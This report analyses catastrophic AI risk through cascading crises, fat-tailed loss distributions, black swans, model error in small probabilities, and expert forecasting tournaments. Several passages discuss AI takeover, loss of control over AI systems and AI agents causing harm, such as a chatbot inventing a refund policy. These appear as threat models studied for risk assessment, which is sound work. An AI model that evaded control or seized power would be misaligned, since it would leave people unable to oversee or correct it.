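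In the branching model, a weaker response raises R for many kinds of harm at once, because fewer people are available to stop each one from spreading. Bales also describes loops in which disinformation raises unemployment, unemployment leaves people alienated, and alienated people believe more disinformation. He worries most about loops that lose little or no strength with each round, which are those with R close to 1 or above it.

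The third claim is that the combined harm causes or amounts to an existential catastrophe. One route is a lasting, extreme concentration of power. Another is a gradual handover of decisions to AI systems that compete for narrow interests or pursue poor measures of human welfare, such as GDP. A third is an AI takeover that would have failed in a healthy society but succeeds in one weakened by the other harms. These routes break some of the starting assumptions, but Bales allows this because the assumptions describe only how the period begins.

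Bales claims only to show that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to deserve study, much as NASA examines ways a mission might fail without arguing that it will. This modest conclusion is compatible with very different probabilities. Someone who gives each of the three claims a 50 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets a 12.5 per cent chance of catastrophe. At 20 per cent each, the chance is 0.8 per cent. Both figures also depend on the background assumptions.

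The size of the interaction matters most, but Bales does not estimate it. As an example of a harmful cyberattack, he cites the WannaCry attack on Britain's National Health Service, which cost £92 million. If typical harms are that size, doubling them through interaction would still leave them far short of an existential catastrophe.

### Gradual erosion and permanent collapse

Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, which a superintelligent system causes abruptly, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to recover until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. This is the shallower valley again, whereas two of Bales's three routes need no trigger.

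She illustrates it with a scenario set in 2040. Manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, mass unemployment and rights violations have already weakened institutions when an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, distrust hampers the response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Kasirzadeh writes that a modest disturbance could be enough once systems are fragile, but the trigger in her scenario is enormous. Losing power across three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society, so the scenario does not show how much the earlier erosion added. A better test would compare the effects of the same small shock on a healthy society and an eroded one.

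She answers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and that Covid-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can become global. That supports the idea that a collapse could spread everywhere, but it does not show that it would be permanent.

Arnscheidt and colleagues offer a reason why recovery might fail. They study global catastrophes of all kinds, taking the death of a tenth of humanity as a rough benchmark, and separate four contributions to the risk:

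- A hazard is the event or process that starts the damage, such as a war or an eruption.
- Vulnerability is the set of weaknesses that determine how much damage a hazard does.
- Amplification is the process that makes the total damage much larger than the direct impact, as when one ship blocked the Suez Canal in 2021 and cost world trade billions of dollars.
- Latent risk is danger that already exists but becomes active only in certain future conditions.

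The aftermath of a collapse is one such condition. Survivors might be unable to industrialise again because earlier generations had used up the most accessible fossil fuels, and people might have forgotten the simpler technologies that modern ones replaced. But survivors could salvage metal from ruined cities more easily than their ancestors could mine it. Arnscheidt and colleagues call any reasoning about such a world speculative. Their framework organises causes but does not estimate probabilities, and they say it is not a complete causal model.

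### "Converging Risks"

In May 2026 a think tank applied similar ideas to security policy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) draws on workshops with more than 300 participants about AI and biological, cyber, nuclear and military risks. It uses a formula common in national security:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

AI may raise all three factors, by giving attackers new abilities, making systems harder to understand and leaving less time to respond. If each factor rose by half, the risk under the formula would be 3.4 times as large. But the Federation warns against taking the formula literally, because the factors affect one another. Polio vaccination, for example, reduced both people's vulnerability and the threat from the virus. An analyst who multiplies such overlapping factors may count the same change twice.

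The report's account of escalation between domains is closer to the branching model. An attack on a command centre that serves both conventional and nuclear forces may look like an attempt to disable a country's nuclear weapons. A cyberattack may provoke a military response, and disinformation may affect how leaders interpret both. AI can make each step more likely by shortening the time people have to check what is happening. In 1983 a false missile warning from a satellite system went no further because the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov disregarded it.

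The Federation presents two theories about whether organisations can keep such chains short. Normal accident theory holds that serious accidents should be expected when a system's parts interact in complex ways and are so tightly coupled that failures spread faster than operators can diagnose them. High-reliability theory draws on aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where constant vigilance, learning from small failures and the authority to halt work have kept dangerous operations safe. These practices developed inside tightly controlled organisations, whereas AI systems often span many companies and countries, act quickly and are hard to inspect. The record of aircraft carriers is therefore limited evidence about AI systems.

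The report treats its worst cases as stress tests and acknowledges that it has little empirical evidence. Its escalation routes can help identify where one crisis might set off another, but the report doesn't estimate how often one step leads to the next.

### When one crisis prevents another

Interactions can also reduce harm. Bales concedes in his notes that a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms, and that AI could make governments more capable. He leaves these effects out because he wants to understand the worst outcomes. That is reasonable for describing a threat, but an estimate of its probability has to include them. If each crisis causes an average of 0.9 others but also prompts reforms that prevent 0.2, the net R is 0.7, and the expected total number of crises falls from 10 to 3.3.

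Such learning takes time. The Iberian blackout spread in about 90 seconds, and the expert panel made its recommendations long afterwards. Only safeguards already in place can interrupt a blackout that fast, though reforms may protect against the next one. Governments have more chance to respond partway through slower crises, such as rising unemployment or a loss of trust, but these crises may also weaken their ability to respond.

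Another objection is that "polycrisis" may be a new name for coincidence. Suppose 20 kinds of crisis each have an independent 10 per cent chance of happening in a given year. Two or more will happen in 61 per cent of years, and three or more in about a third of years, by chance alone. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* uses the word loosely for several AI risks that "play out simultaneously", although its example is a causal chain in which an AI race leads to an authoritarian regime that then launches a cyberattack. Arnscheidt and colleagues prefer a stricter definition from Lawrence and colleagues (2024), which requires a "causal entanglement" of crises that makes humanity's prospects significantly worse. Under that definition, calling a year with many crises a polycrisis requires showing that some of them caused or worsened others.

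### Measuring how strongly crises interact

The most direct evidence would be a record of failures that shows what caused each one. R is then the share of failures that were caused by other failures. If 100 initial failures led to 150 more, R is 150 ÷ 250, or 0.6.

Epidemiologists can also estimate R from less information. *Inference of R₀ and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution of Stuttering Chains* estimates it from the sizes of outbreaks that died out. *Using Routine Surveillance Data to Estimate the Epidemic Potential of Emerging Zoonoses* uses the share of cases that people caught from animals. If every case is equally likely to be detected, that share is 1 − R, so a share of 40 per cent again gives an R of 0.6. The equivalent for crises is the share that no earlier crisis caused.

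Qi and colleagues estimate the links between failures from the number of each type in successive generations, without needing to know which failure caused which. Their method needs far fewer cascades than counting the outcomes directly, but they could simulate as many as they wanted, whereas global crises are few and investigators often disagree about what caused them. Two crises that come close together may also share a cause, with neither triggering the other.

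Small failures that went no further are as important to record as large ones. In the example with an R of 0.6, about 55 of the 100 initial failures would cause nothing else. If a database left out those 55, R would appear to be 0.77 and the expected total per initial failure 4.3 instead of 2.5. News reports and lists of famous disasters have this bias. Precision also matters more as R approaches 1. Even a range as narrow as 0.85 to 0.95 allows an expected total of anywhere from 7 to 20.

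For AI, such a database would need dated incidents and near misses, the systems each one affected, the models and suppliers those systems shared, and what stopped the damage from spreading. Researchers could add controlled tests that introduce an error into one AI system and count how many connected systems pass it on. Kasirzadeh calls for modeling these feedbacks and checking the models against historical data and experiments. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes research on risks from interacting AI systems as only beginning.

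Thresholds are harder to measure because a system may look stable until shortly before it tips. Scientists have looked for early warning signals, but Arnscheidt and colleagues note that these have so far been more useful for explaining past tipping points than for predicting new ones.

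## Whether harms from technology and AI have fat tails

The sizes of losses from past disasters indicate how fat the tail of the distribution is, and therefore whether one future disaster could cause greater losses than all the previous ones combined.

### Estimating a tail

Many fat tails follow a power law, which means that very large harms become rarer in the same way as under a Pareto distribution:

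P(X > x) ≈ C × x^(−α)

Here C is a constant and α is the tail exponent. A smaller exponent means a fatter tail. If α is 2, a harm ten times as large is 100 times as rare, but if α is 0.5, it is only about three times as rare. As before, the average is infinite if α is 1 or less.

Statisticians estimate tails with extreme value theory. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) describes the theory's three types of tail: a fat one, a thin one, and one that stops at a finite limit. To find out which applies, analysts usually choose a high threshold and fit a curve to the events above it. A simple version, the Hill estimator, divides the size of each of these events by the threshold, averages the natural logarithms of the results, and divides one by that average. Losses of 2, 4 and 8 times the threshold give an exponent of 0.72, although three events are too few for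 a reliable estimate. Lowering the threshold provides more events, but ordinary events may follow a different pattern from extreme ones.

The average is much harder to estimate. Suppose a technology causes a loss of 1 million euros in an ordinary year, but each year has a 1 in 200 chance of a disaster that causes a loss of 1 billion. The true average is about 6 million a year. About 90 per cent of 20-year records would contain no disaster and show an average of 1 million. The other 10 per cent would show an average of about 51 million or more. No 20-year record would show an average close to the true one, and most would show one that is far too low.

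Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, apply this to forecasts of Covid-19 deaths. In one lognormal example, 85 per cent of outcomes are below the average, and half are below 13 per cent of the average. A forecaster who correctly gave the average would therefore seem to have exaggerated most of the time. They write that for a Pareto distribution with an exponent of about 1.13, the average of 10¹⁴ observations is only as reliable as the average of 30 observations from a normal distribution. They treat any variable with an exponent of 2.5 or less as impossible to forecast in practice, and recommend studying the tail instead, as Dutch engineers do when they build dykes for extreme sea levels.

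Epidemics are hard to forecast because small errors in the growth rate compound into large errors in the outcome. An outbreak that grows by 12 per cent a day for 100 days ends up about six times as large as one that grows by 10 per cent. Compounding also means that a thin-tailed distribution of growth rates can produce a power-law distribution of deaths.

### Pandemics, nuclear accidents and cyber losses

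Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected data on 72 epidemics from 429 BC to early 2020 that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million. They fitted a tail to the 25 epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths and got a tail exponent of 0.62. To test whether errors in the historical figures affected this result, they randomly changed every toll by up to 20 per cent and repeated this 10,000 times. The exponent always stayed below 1.

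That test covers errors in the death tolls, but not the chance that the epidemics that occurred were unusual. Cirillo and Taleb's standard error implies a range of roughly 0.4 to 1.7 for the exponent, so the data alone don't rule out a value above 1. They acknowledge this in a footnote, but argue that the sample average would still be unreliable.

Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and found that a lognormal distribution fits them equally well. A power law fit adequately only for the 21 largest, and its exponent kept rising with the size threshold, as it would with lognormal data. Corral and Taleb both use "fat-tailed" only for power laws, which is why Corral says the tail may not be fat. This report uses the term more broadly, to include lognormal distributions.

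*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) compiles 174 nuclear power accidents from 1946 to 2014 and puts a dollar cost on each, including 6 million dollars per death. It estimates a tail exponent of about 0.55 from the 59 accidents since 1980 that cost at least 20 million dollars. Fukushima accounted for nearly 60 per cent of the total cost of the 174 accidents, so leaving it out would cut the average cost by more than half.

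Wheatley and colleagues found that accidents per reactor had become less frequent since the 1970s. The median cost per accident also fell after 1980, from 283 to 77 million dollars, but the tail of the cost distribution became much fatter. Better safety may have prevented moderate accidents without preventing the worst ones. Wheatley and colleagues note that companies may also have begun to report more small accidents, which alone would lower the median.

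Engineers usually estimate nuclear risk by listing sequences of failures and giving each a probability. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) reports that this method predicts hardly any accidents costing more than a billion dollars, whereas the accident record follows a power law with no visible cut-off. Defenders of the method reply that many of these analyses were never meant to cover external events such as tsunamis. Some nuclear experts object to pooling past accidents, because the industry redesigns its plants after each one. Wheatley and colleagues answer that insurers find stable patterns in other industries that learn from their mistakes.

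Cyber losses have similar exponents. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites studies by Eling and co-authors that estimate them at between 0.6 and 0.7. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) examined losses from 2008 to 2020 and generally found exponents below 1, regardless of business sector. It warns that exponents this low could make cyber risk uninsurable.

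In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) studied events that hit several organisations at once. They used a language model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 such events behind over 5,000 claims. They measured each event by its number of victims, adjusted for the number of claims in each year, because insurance payments are capped and exclude the deductible, so they can understate the true loss. An event ten times as large was five to seven times as rare. Extrapolating, they expect an event 100 times as large as the biggest in their data about once every 206 years, with losses of 100 to 250 billion dollars.

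| Harm | Events used for the tail | Tail exponent | A tenfold larger harm is rarer by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in epidemics | 25 of 72 since 429 BC | 0.62 | 4 |
| Cost of nuclear accidents | 59 since 1980 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 3 to 4 |
| Victims of cyber events | Over 150 from 2020 to 2024 | 0.7 to 0.85 | 5 to 7 |

The cyber estimate extrapolates from five years of data to two centuries. It also assumes that losses rise with the number of victims, and only four events in the data had known losses of around a billion dollars or more. All four were among the ten events with the most victims, which supports the assumption, but one ranked only seventh. Henderson and colleagues call the power law plausible, meaning that their tests did not rule it out.

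### The objection that losses have a limit

A tail exponent below 1 implies an infinite average, which is impossible for a real harm because an epidemic can't kill more people than are alive and an accident can't destroy more wealth than exists. Critics can fairly say that a model with such an exponent is wrong somewhere.

Cirillo and Taleb accept that deaths have a limit but reply that it is too far above the observed tolls to make the sample average reliable. They transformed the data so that the limit of 7.7 billion deaths moved to infinity, fitted the tail, and converted the result back. This gave an average of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics above the threshold, compared with 13.9 million in the record. They call the 20.1 million figure the "shadow mean" because it accounts for disasters that could happen but are missing from the sample.

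A simpler calculation shows where such an average comes from. If epidemic death tolls follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 200,000 deaths and an exponent of 0.62, and any toll above 7.7 billion is counted as 7.7 billion, the average is about 29 million deaths. About 88 per cent of that average comes from epidemics deadlier than the Black Death, the worst in the record. A sample of 25 epidemics from this distribution has a 64 per cent chance of containing none that deadly.

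The reply is therefore sound, but it also exposes a weakness in the estimate. The average depends heavily on where the limit is and on whether the power law continues up to it, and the record covers neither. If the limit were ten times lower, for example, the average would fall from 29 million to 12 million.

The historical average is also too low under Corral's alternative. With the same limit, the lognormal curve that Corral fitted to all 72 epidemics has an average of about 14 million deaths, nearly three times the observed 4.9 million. The choice between the two distributions still matters a great deal for the most extreme tolls.

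An upper limit on losses is more reassuring when it is close to losses that have already happened. A power cut on an isolated island cannot affect more people than live there. But even the 206-year cyber event would cost less than 1 per cent of the world's annual output, so the world's total wealth hardly limits cyber losses. The world's population limits how many people a disaster can kill, but reaching that limit would mean human extinction.

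### What the AI record contains

Insurers have no comparable body of data on AI. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (July 2026), Trout, Koyejo and colleagues urged them to build a shared database of incidents. Most AI losses currently fall under general policies that do not mention AI, which makes them hard to count. The group behind the paper includes insurers with an interest in the new market, as well as AI researchers.

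Trout and colleagues see two trends in AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with little human oversight. Benchmark scores suggest that agents are becoming more accurate and better aligned, so they should fail less often per use. But the worst incidents seem to be getting worse. A typical example in 2022 was a chatbot that invented a refund policy, but by 2025 families were suing over deaths. They regard this as a sign of thickening tails.

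A larger maximum loss is weak evidence that the tail has changed, because the maximum also rises when there are more incidents. The report says business spending on the most advanced AI grew by over 300 per cent in 2025. If incidents also quadrupled and the tail stayed the same, the largest loss would typically be about 2.5 times as large with a tail exponent of 1.5, and about seven times as large with an exponent of 0.7. Researchers would need the sizes of many losses, including moderate ones, to show that the tail had changed.

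They would also need to separate losses from warnings. The OECD's *Nassim Taleb Warns of Potential Market Crash and Bankruptcies* (February 2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents and hazards, records a forecast about share prices. It is correctly labelled a hazard, because AI had not yet caused the harm, but anyone who counted it as an incident would be measuring how much people worry.

Some extrapolation from other technologies is reasonable. Attacks that use AI to exploit common software are still cyberattacks, so their losses may well have a tail similar to that of other cyberattacks. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies provide the models behind more than 80 per cent of deployments. A defect in one of those models could affect many customers at once, as a faulty software update can.

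In their worst economic case, direct damage of about 100 billion dollars could erase several trillion dollars of output if it caused a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover. The direct damage is within the range that Henderson and colleagues extrapolate for cyber events. The larger loss depends on how businesses and insurers would react. As a precedent, the report cites insurers' withdrawal of terrorism cover after 11 September 2001.

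An AI system escaping human control would be a different kind of event from smaller AI incidents, which may reveal little about it. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) concludes that the largest nuclear accidents, for example, are "dragon kings", which are too big to fit even the fat tail that describes the rest. Wheatley and colleagues link them to a runaway process that ordinary accidents lack. If loss of control over AI also involved its own mechanism, even a complete record of chatbot failures could lead us to overestimate or underestimate its probability.

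Scenario models don't fill this gap. *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks* projects 19 indicators to 2075 under five imagined disasters, including a runaway AI. In the model, the world recovers from any single catastrophe within 25 years, but three to five catastrophes that occur together and interact modestly put humanity on a path towards extinction. The authors chose the size of each shock and the strength of the interactions, so the result follows from those choices and is not evidence that real disasters would behave this way.

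Without data, the best guide to whether a harm has a fat tail is how it would spread. Taleb told the podcaster Joseph Walker, in *Nassim Taleb — Meditations on Extremistan*, that people should assume a fat tail unless they know of something that rules out extreme values. Biology rules out a person five kilometres tall, but nothing comparable limits a price or a contagion. By this standard, the harm is limited when one chatbot gives one customer bad advice, but it has no obvious limit when errors spread from system to system or when millions of copies of a system share a flaw.

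### Whether an AI disaster would be a black swan

Some people argue that the arrival of general AI with human-level abilities would be a black swan. Such inventions have few precedents, and experts have misjudged them badly. In 1901 Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was fifty years away, and he flew two years later. Nobody knows what form this kind of AI will take, so its worst effects may differ from the scenarios people already discuss.

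One objection to calling an AI disaster a black swan is that an event cannot be outside normal expectations if experts have been forecasting it for years. Taleb rejected the label for Covid-19 for this reason. He also denies that the 2008 financial crisis was a black swan, comparing it to the eventual crash of a plane with an incompetent pilot. But the label depends on the observer, so an AI disaster could still be a black swan for people who had never taken the warnings seriously.

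Mueller and Stewart (2016) find Taleb's definition of a black swan hard to apply in *The curse of the Black Swan*. Many people had called American house prices a bubble, yet the timing and extent of the 2008 crash came as a great surprise. People had also considered attacks like Pearl Harbor and 11 September before they happened. People could likewise expect an AI disaster in general but be surprised by its date, form and size, so whether it counts as a black swan depends on how specific the forecast has to be.

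*Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks* describes a 2022 statistical method by De Marzo and colleagues that sorts extreme events into white, grey and black swans, and might not count Covid-19 as a black swan. The method's cut-off depends on an initial sample of similar events. No such sample exists for AI catastrophes, so the method would not settle how to classify them.

*The Black Swan* also argues that major inventions cannot be predicted, because anyone in the Stone Age who could foresee the wheel in detail would already know how to build one. *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (Häggström, 2026) compares this with a recent argument by the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi, who calls forecasts of smarter-than-human AI by 2030 baseless because nobody can specify the steps that would produce it. Häggström replies that this reasoning would rule out forecasting any invention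 before someone knew how to make it. Not knowing the steps makes the date uncertain, but it is no reason to think the date is far off.

Mueller and Stewart's main objection is that the consequences of a shock depend more on the reaction than on the event. A bomb on an Air India flight from Canada in 1985 killed 329 people, 280 of them Canadians, almost the same share of Canada's population as the United States lost on 11 September. Canada tightened airport security and opened an investigation, while the United States went to war.

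They also warn against treating an aberration as a sign of more to come. After the attacks of 11 September, American intelligence agencies expected a second and worse wave. By 2016, hardly any terrorist attack had done a tenth as much damage as those of 11 September, yet about three quarters of Americans still expected another major attack soon.

Fat tails are compatible with much of this warning. If 20 comparable disasters have happened and their causes stay the same, the chance that the next one will be the largest yet is 1 in 21, however fat the tail. The tail determines how far a new record is likely to exceed the old one. With a tail exponent of 1.5, a new record has an even chance of being at least 1.6 times as large as the old one. With a fatter tail, at an exponent of 0.6, it has an even chance of being at least 3.2 times as large. A shocking event is therefore weak evidence that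 the next one will be worse, but it is some evidence of how bad the worst could be.

The causes of harm from AI change as systems become more capable. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks agents can complete without help doubles roughly every four months. A serious incident could be unusual for the system that caused it but still be an early sign of incidents with more capable successors. Investigators would have to find out whether the cause was specific to one product or likely to grow with capability.

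### What Taleb has said about AI

Taleb's recent public warnings about AI have mostly concerned financial markets. In February 2026 he called the rise in AI shares fragile and too dependent on a few companies, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Boom Nearing Its End?* He thought some software companies might go bankrupt and advised investors to protect themselves against a crash. In October he criticised "naive" investors who buy anything connected with AI, because the pioneers of a technology seldom end up with the profits, according to InternetUA's *Насім Талеб про пастку фондового ринку та наївні інвестиції в ШІ* (2026). Taleb advises Universa, an investment firm known for hedging against crashes, so he has a professional interest in such warnings. They could also be right even if AI is harmless to humanity.

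Taleb was dismissive of AI's danger to humanity when Walker interviewed him in about 2024. He saw no immediate reason to stop AI, called a robot takeover a stretch of the imagination, and said that people could shut down a computer. Walker asked what should happen if AI could automate AI research and improve itself. Taleb answered that people should worry about it then and impose constraints, but that they could not constrain research ahead of time.

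This is hard to reconcile with his position on pandemics. In 2020 Taleb and colleagues wrote that "an existential risk needs to be killed in the egg", while doing so is still cheap, and criticised people who wanted to wait for more evidence. But they limited this rule to harms that multiply and threaten whole systems. Taleb told Walker that he doesn't apply it to nuclear power, because a reactor explosion in California would not affect Bogotá.

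His view of AI therefore depends on whether its harms would stay local, and the evidence on that has changed since the interview. In April 2026, according to Trout and colleagues, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. An attack using those flaws could spread to computers worldwide, and shutting down the one where it started would not stop it.

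## How far estimates of rare outcomes can be trusted

Every estimate of a rare disaster's probability depends on an argument that may contain a mistake, whether the estimate comes from fitting the tail of a distribution or from a chain of premises. When the estimated probability is very small, the chance of a mistake can matter more than the estimate.

### When the calculation may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for this. Let X be the catastrophe and A the case in which the argument is sound:

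P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flawed argument then adds a risk of one in a million, which makes the total about a thousand times the reported figure. A more precise calculation of P(X | A) would hardly change that total.

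Flaws are common enough to affect how far estimates of rare outcomes can be trusted. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model which implies that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of papers if all received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff have strong reasons to be careful, yet they get 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong. Models can also be wrong, as in the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, whose designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had neglected the contribution of one form of lithium.

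The second probability, P(X | not A), is much harder to estimate. If the catastrophe had a one in ten chance of happening when the argument is flawed, the total in the example would be one in 10,000. If it had a one in a million chance, the total would be two in a billion.

A particle accelerator at Brookhaven in New York illustrates both probabilities. An influential analysis put the chance that it would create a form of matter that would consume the Earth below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3 per cent chance of a flaw. It did contain a flaw, because it treated the survival of planets and stars as evidence of safety, although nobody would be alive to observe that their own planet had been destroyed. The accelerator ran for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected this. Their corrected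 limit was below one in a trillion per year, so the original reassuring conclusion still held.

Ord and colleagues answer several objections:

- Doubt about an argument could lower the risk as well as raise it. They agree in general, but when an estimate is close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. For the same reason, doubt lowers estimates close to 100 per cent.
- The reasoning might seem to forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. They reply that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world.
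- Their own argument could be wrong. If there is a 90 per cent chance that people should take safety reports at face value, the revised risk in the main example is still one in ten million, a hundred times the reported figure.

A second argument helps if it does not share the first one's flaws. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, both fail one time in a million, and the risk in the example drops to about two in a billion. If a tenth of the flaws affect both arguments, the risk is about one in ten million. Checking a calculation with the same theory and data therefore gives little protection against flaws in that theory or data.

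Model error affects middling estimates such as Carlsmith's 5 per cent differently, because doubting the argument behind such an estimate does not by itself favour a higher or a lower figure. If there is a 30 per cent chance that Carlsmith's argument is unsound, the overall risk could be anywhere from 3.5 per cent, if catastrophe is impossible in that case, to 33.5 per cent, if it is certain.

### "Dissolving" AI risk

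Even if the argument is sound, its inputs are uncertain. In "Dissolving AI Risk" (2022), Froolow, a pseudonymous health economist, argued that people who multiply single best guesses misunderstand AI risk. The title alludes to a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord that used similar methods to explain why humanity has seen no aliens.

Froolow surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk about catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The survey used a modified version of Carlsmith's steps. Froolow then ran 5,000 simulations, drawing a figure for each step at random from the answers. The chance of catastrophe was below 3 per cent in about half of the simulations and at least 50 per cent in about one in twenty.

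The pattern arises because a product of probabilities never exceeds its smallest factor, so one very low probability makes the whole estimate low. Uncertain inputs therefore tend to produce many low-risk worlds and a few high-risk ones.

But the average risk does not necessarily fall. Suppose a catastrophe needs six steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 10 or 90 per cent. The average probability of each step is then 50 per cent, and multiplying the six averages gives 1.6 per cent.

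| | Uncertainties independent | All six probabilities high or low together |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 1.6% | 26.6% |
| Chance that the true risk is below 1% | 89% | 50% |
| Chance that the true risk is 53% | 1.6% | 50% |

If the uncertainties are independent, the average risk is 1.6 per cent, the same as if every step were known to have a 50 per cent probability, but the true risk is probably far lower. More than half of that average comes from the one combination in 64 in which all six probabilities are high.

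If the probabilities tend to be high or low together, the average rises. For two uncertain probabilities X and Y, with E for the average:

E(X × Y) = E(X) × E(Y) + Cov(X, Y)

The covariance, Cov, is zero if X and Y are independent and positive if high values of one tend to occur with high values of the other. A positive covariance is plausible in AI risk. For example, if AI systems turn out to be much harder to understand than people expect, they will probably be harder to make safe and to stop.

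Froolow's survey shows how much correlation between answers can matter. The simulations could draw one step from an optimist and the next from a pessimist, which lost the correlation between each person's answers. Their average risk was about 9.6 per cent. When Froolow instead multiplied each respondent's own answers, the average was about 17.3 per cent. The figures are not perfectly comparable, because some respondents skipped questions. Froolow accepted that correlation was the strongest objection to the method, but argued that the correlations in the survey were too weak to overturn the general pattern.

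Froolow's headline estimate was lower still, at 1.6 per cent, because it was a geometric mean of the odds. Some forecasters prefer this method for pooling several people's opinions, and it has done well in some tests. But it does not give the overall chance of an event when the risk itself is uncertain. If the risk is equally likely to be 1 or 50 per cent, the overall chance is 25.5 per cent, but the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to only 9 per cent.

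The argument is more useful for deciding what to research. If most possible worlds are fairly safe and a few are very dangerous, finding out which kind we live in may be more valuable than refining the estimate of average risk. In Froolow's results, one of the most informative questions was whether people could contain an AI system that was trying to take power.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

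Researchers can also judge estimates by the record of the people who make them. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They made individual forecasts, discussed them in teams, and tried to persuade one another.

In *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median expert gave a 6 per cent chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster 1 per cent. The institute could reward accuracy only on questions that would soon have answers, so for forecasts beyond 2030 it rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say.

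The two groups differed most on AI. Hadshar gives these medians in a summary written with the institute. Catastrophe means that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people remain.

| Caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
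| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

A survey after the tournament asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 rose from about 0.2 to 1 per cent, and the experts' rose from 2 to 6 per cent. The question covered extinction from any cause, so the increase is not all due to AI. Much of the disagreement between the two groups remained under this assumption.

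The superforecasters' figure for 2030 is one in a million, which is so low that the risk from a mistake in their reasoning could exceed it. A one in a thousand chance that their reasoning is wrong, with a one in a hundred chance of extinction if it is, would alone add ten in a million. Some participants gave a probability of exactly zero, and most of them were superforecasters, according to *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*. They may have meant "negligible", but a literal zero would mean that no evidence could change their minds.

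People also struggle to express very small probabilities. In a separate survey of college graduates, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent. When the researchers asked for odds of "one in so many" and gave examples of rare events, estimates were about a million times lower. The examples may explain some of the difference, and practised forecasters are probably less sensitive to wording. Still, a median of 1 or 2 per cent from people who have seldom thought about such probabilities may largely reflect the wording of the question.

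Few participants changed their minds during four months of argument. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views once the prospect of being proved wrong became remote. The participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme long-range forecasts but ordinary short-range ones. The sample may also have widened the gap between experts and superforecasters. About 42 per cent of the experts, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which existential risk is a major concern.

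### How the early forecasts turned out

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. They also improved faster than expected on three benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems.

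| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

All four outcomes depended largely on the rapid improvement of language models, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. Each outcome alone favours the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters' by only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a one in 32,000 chance of all four and the experts' about one in 500, which would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

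*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier contest, from 2021 to 2023, in which AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. The machine learning researchers improved by the second year, but the superforecasters kept guessing too low.

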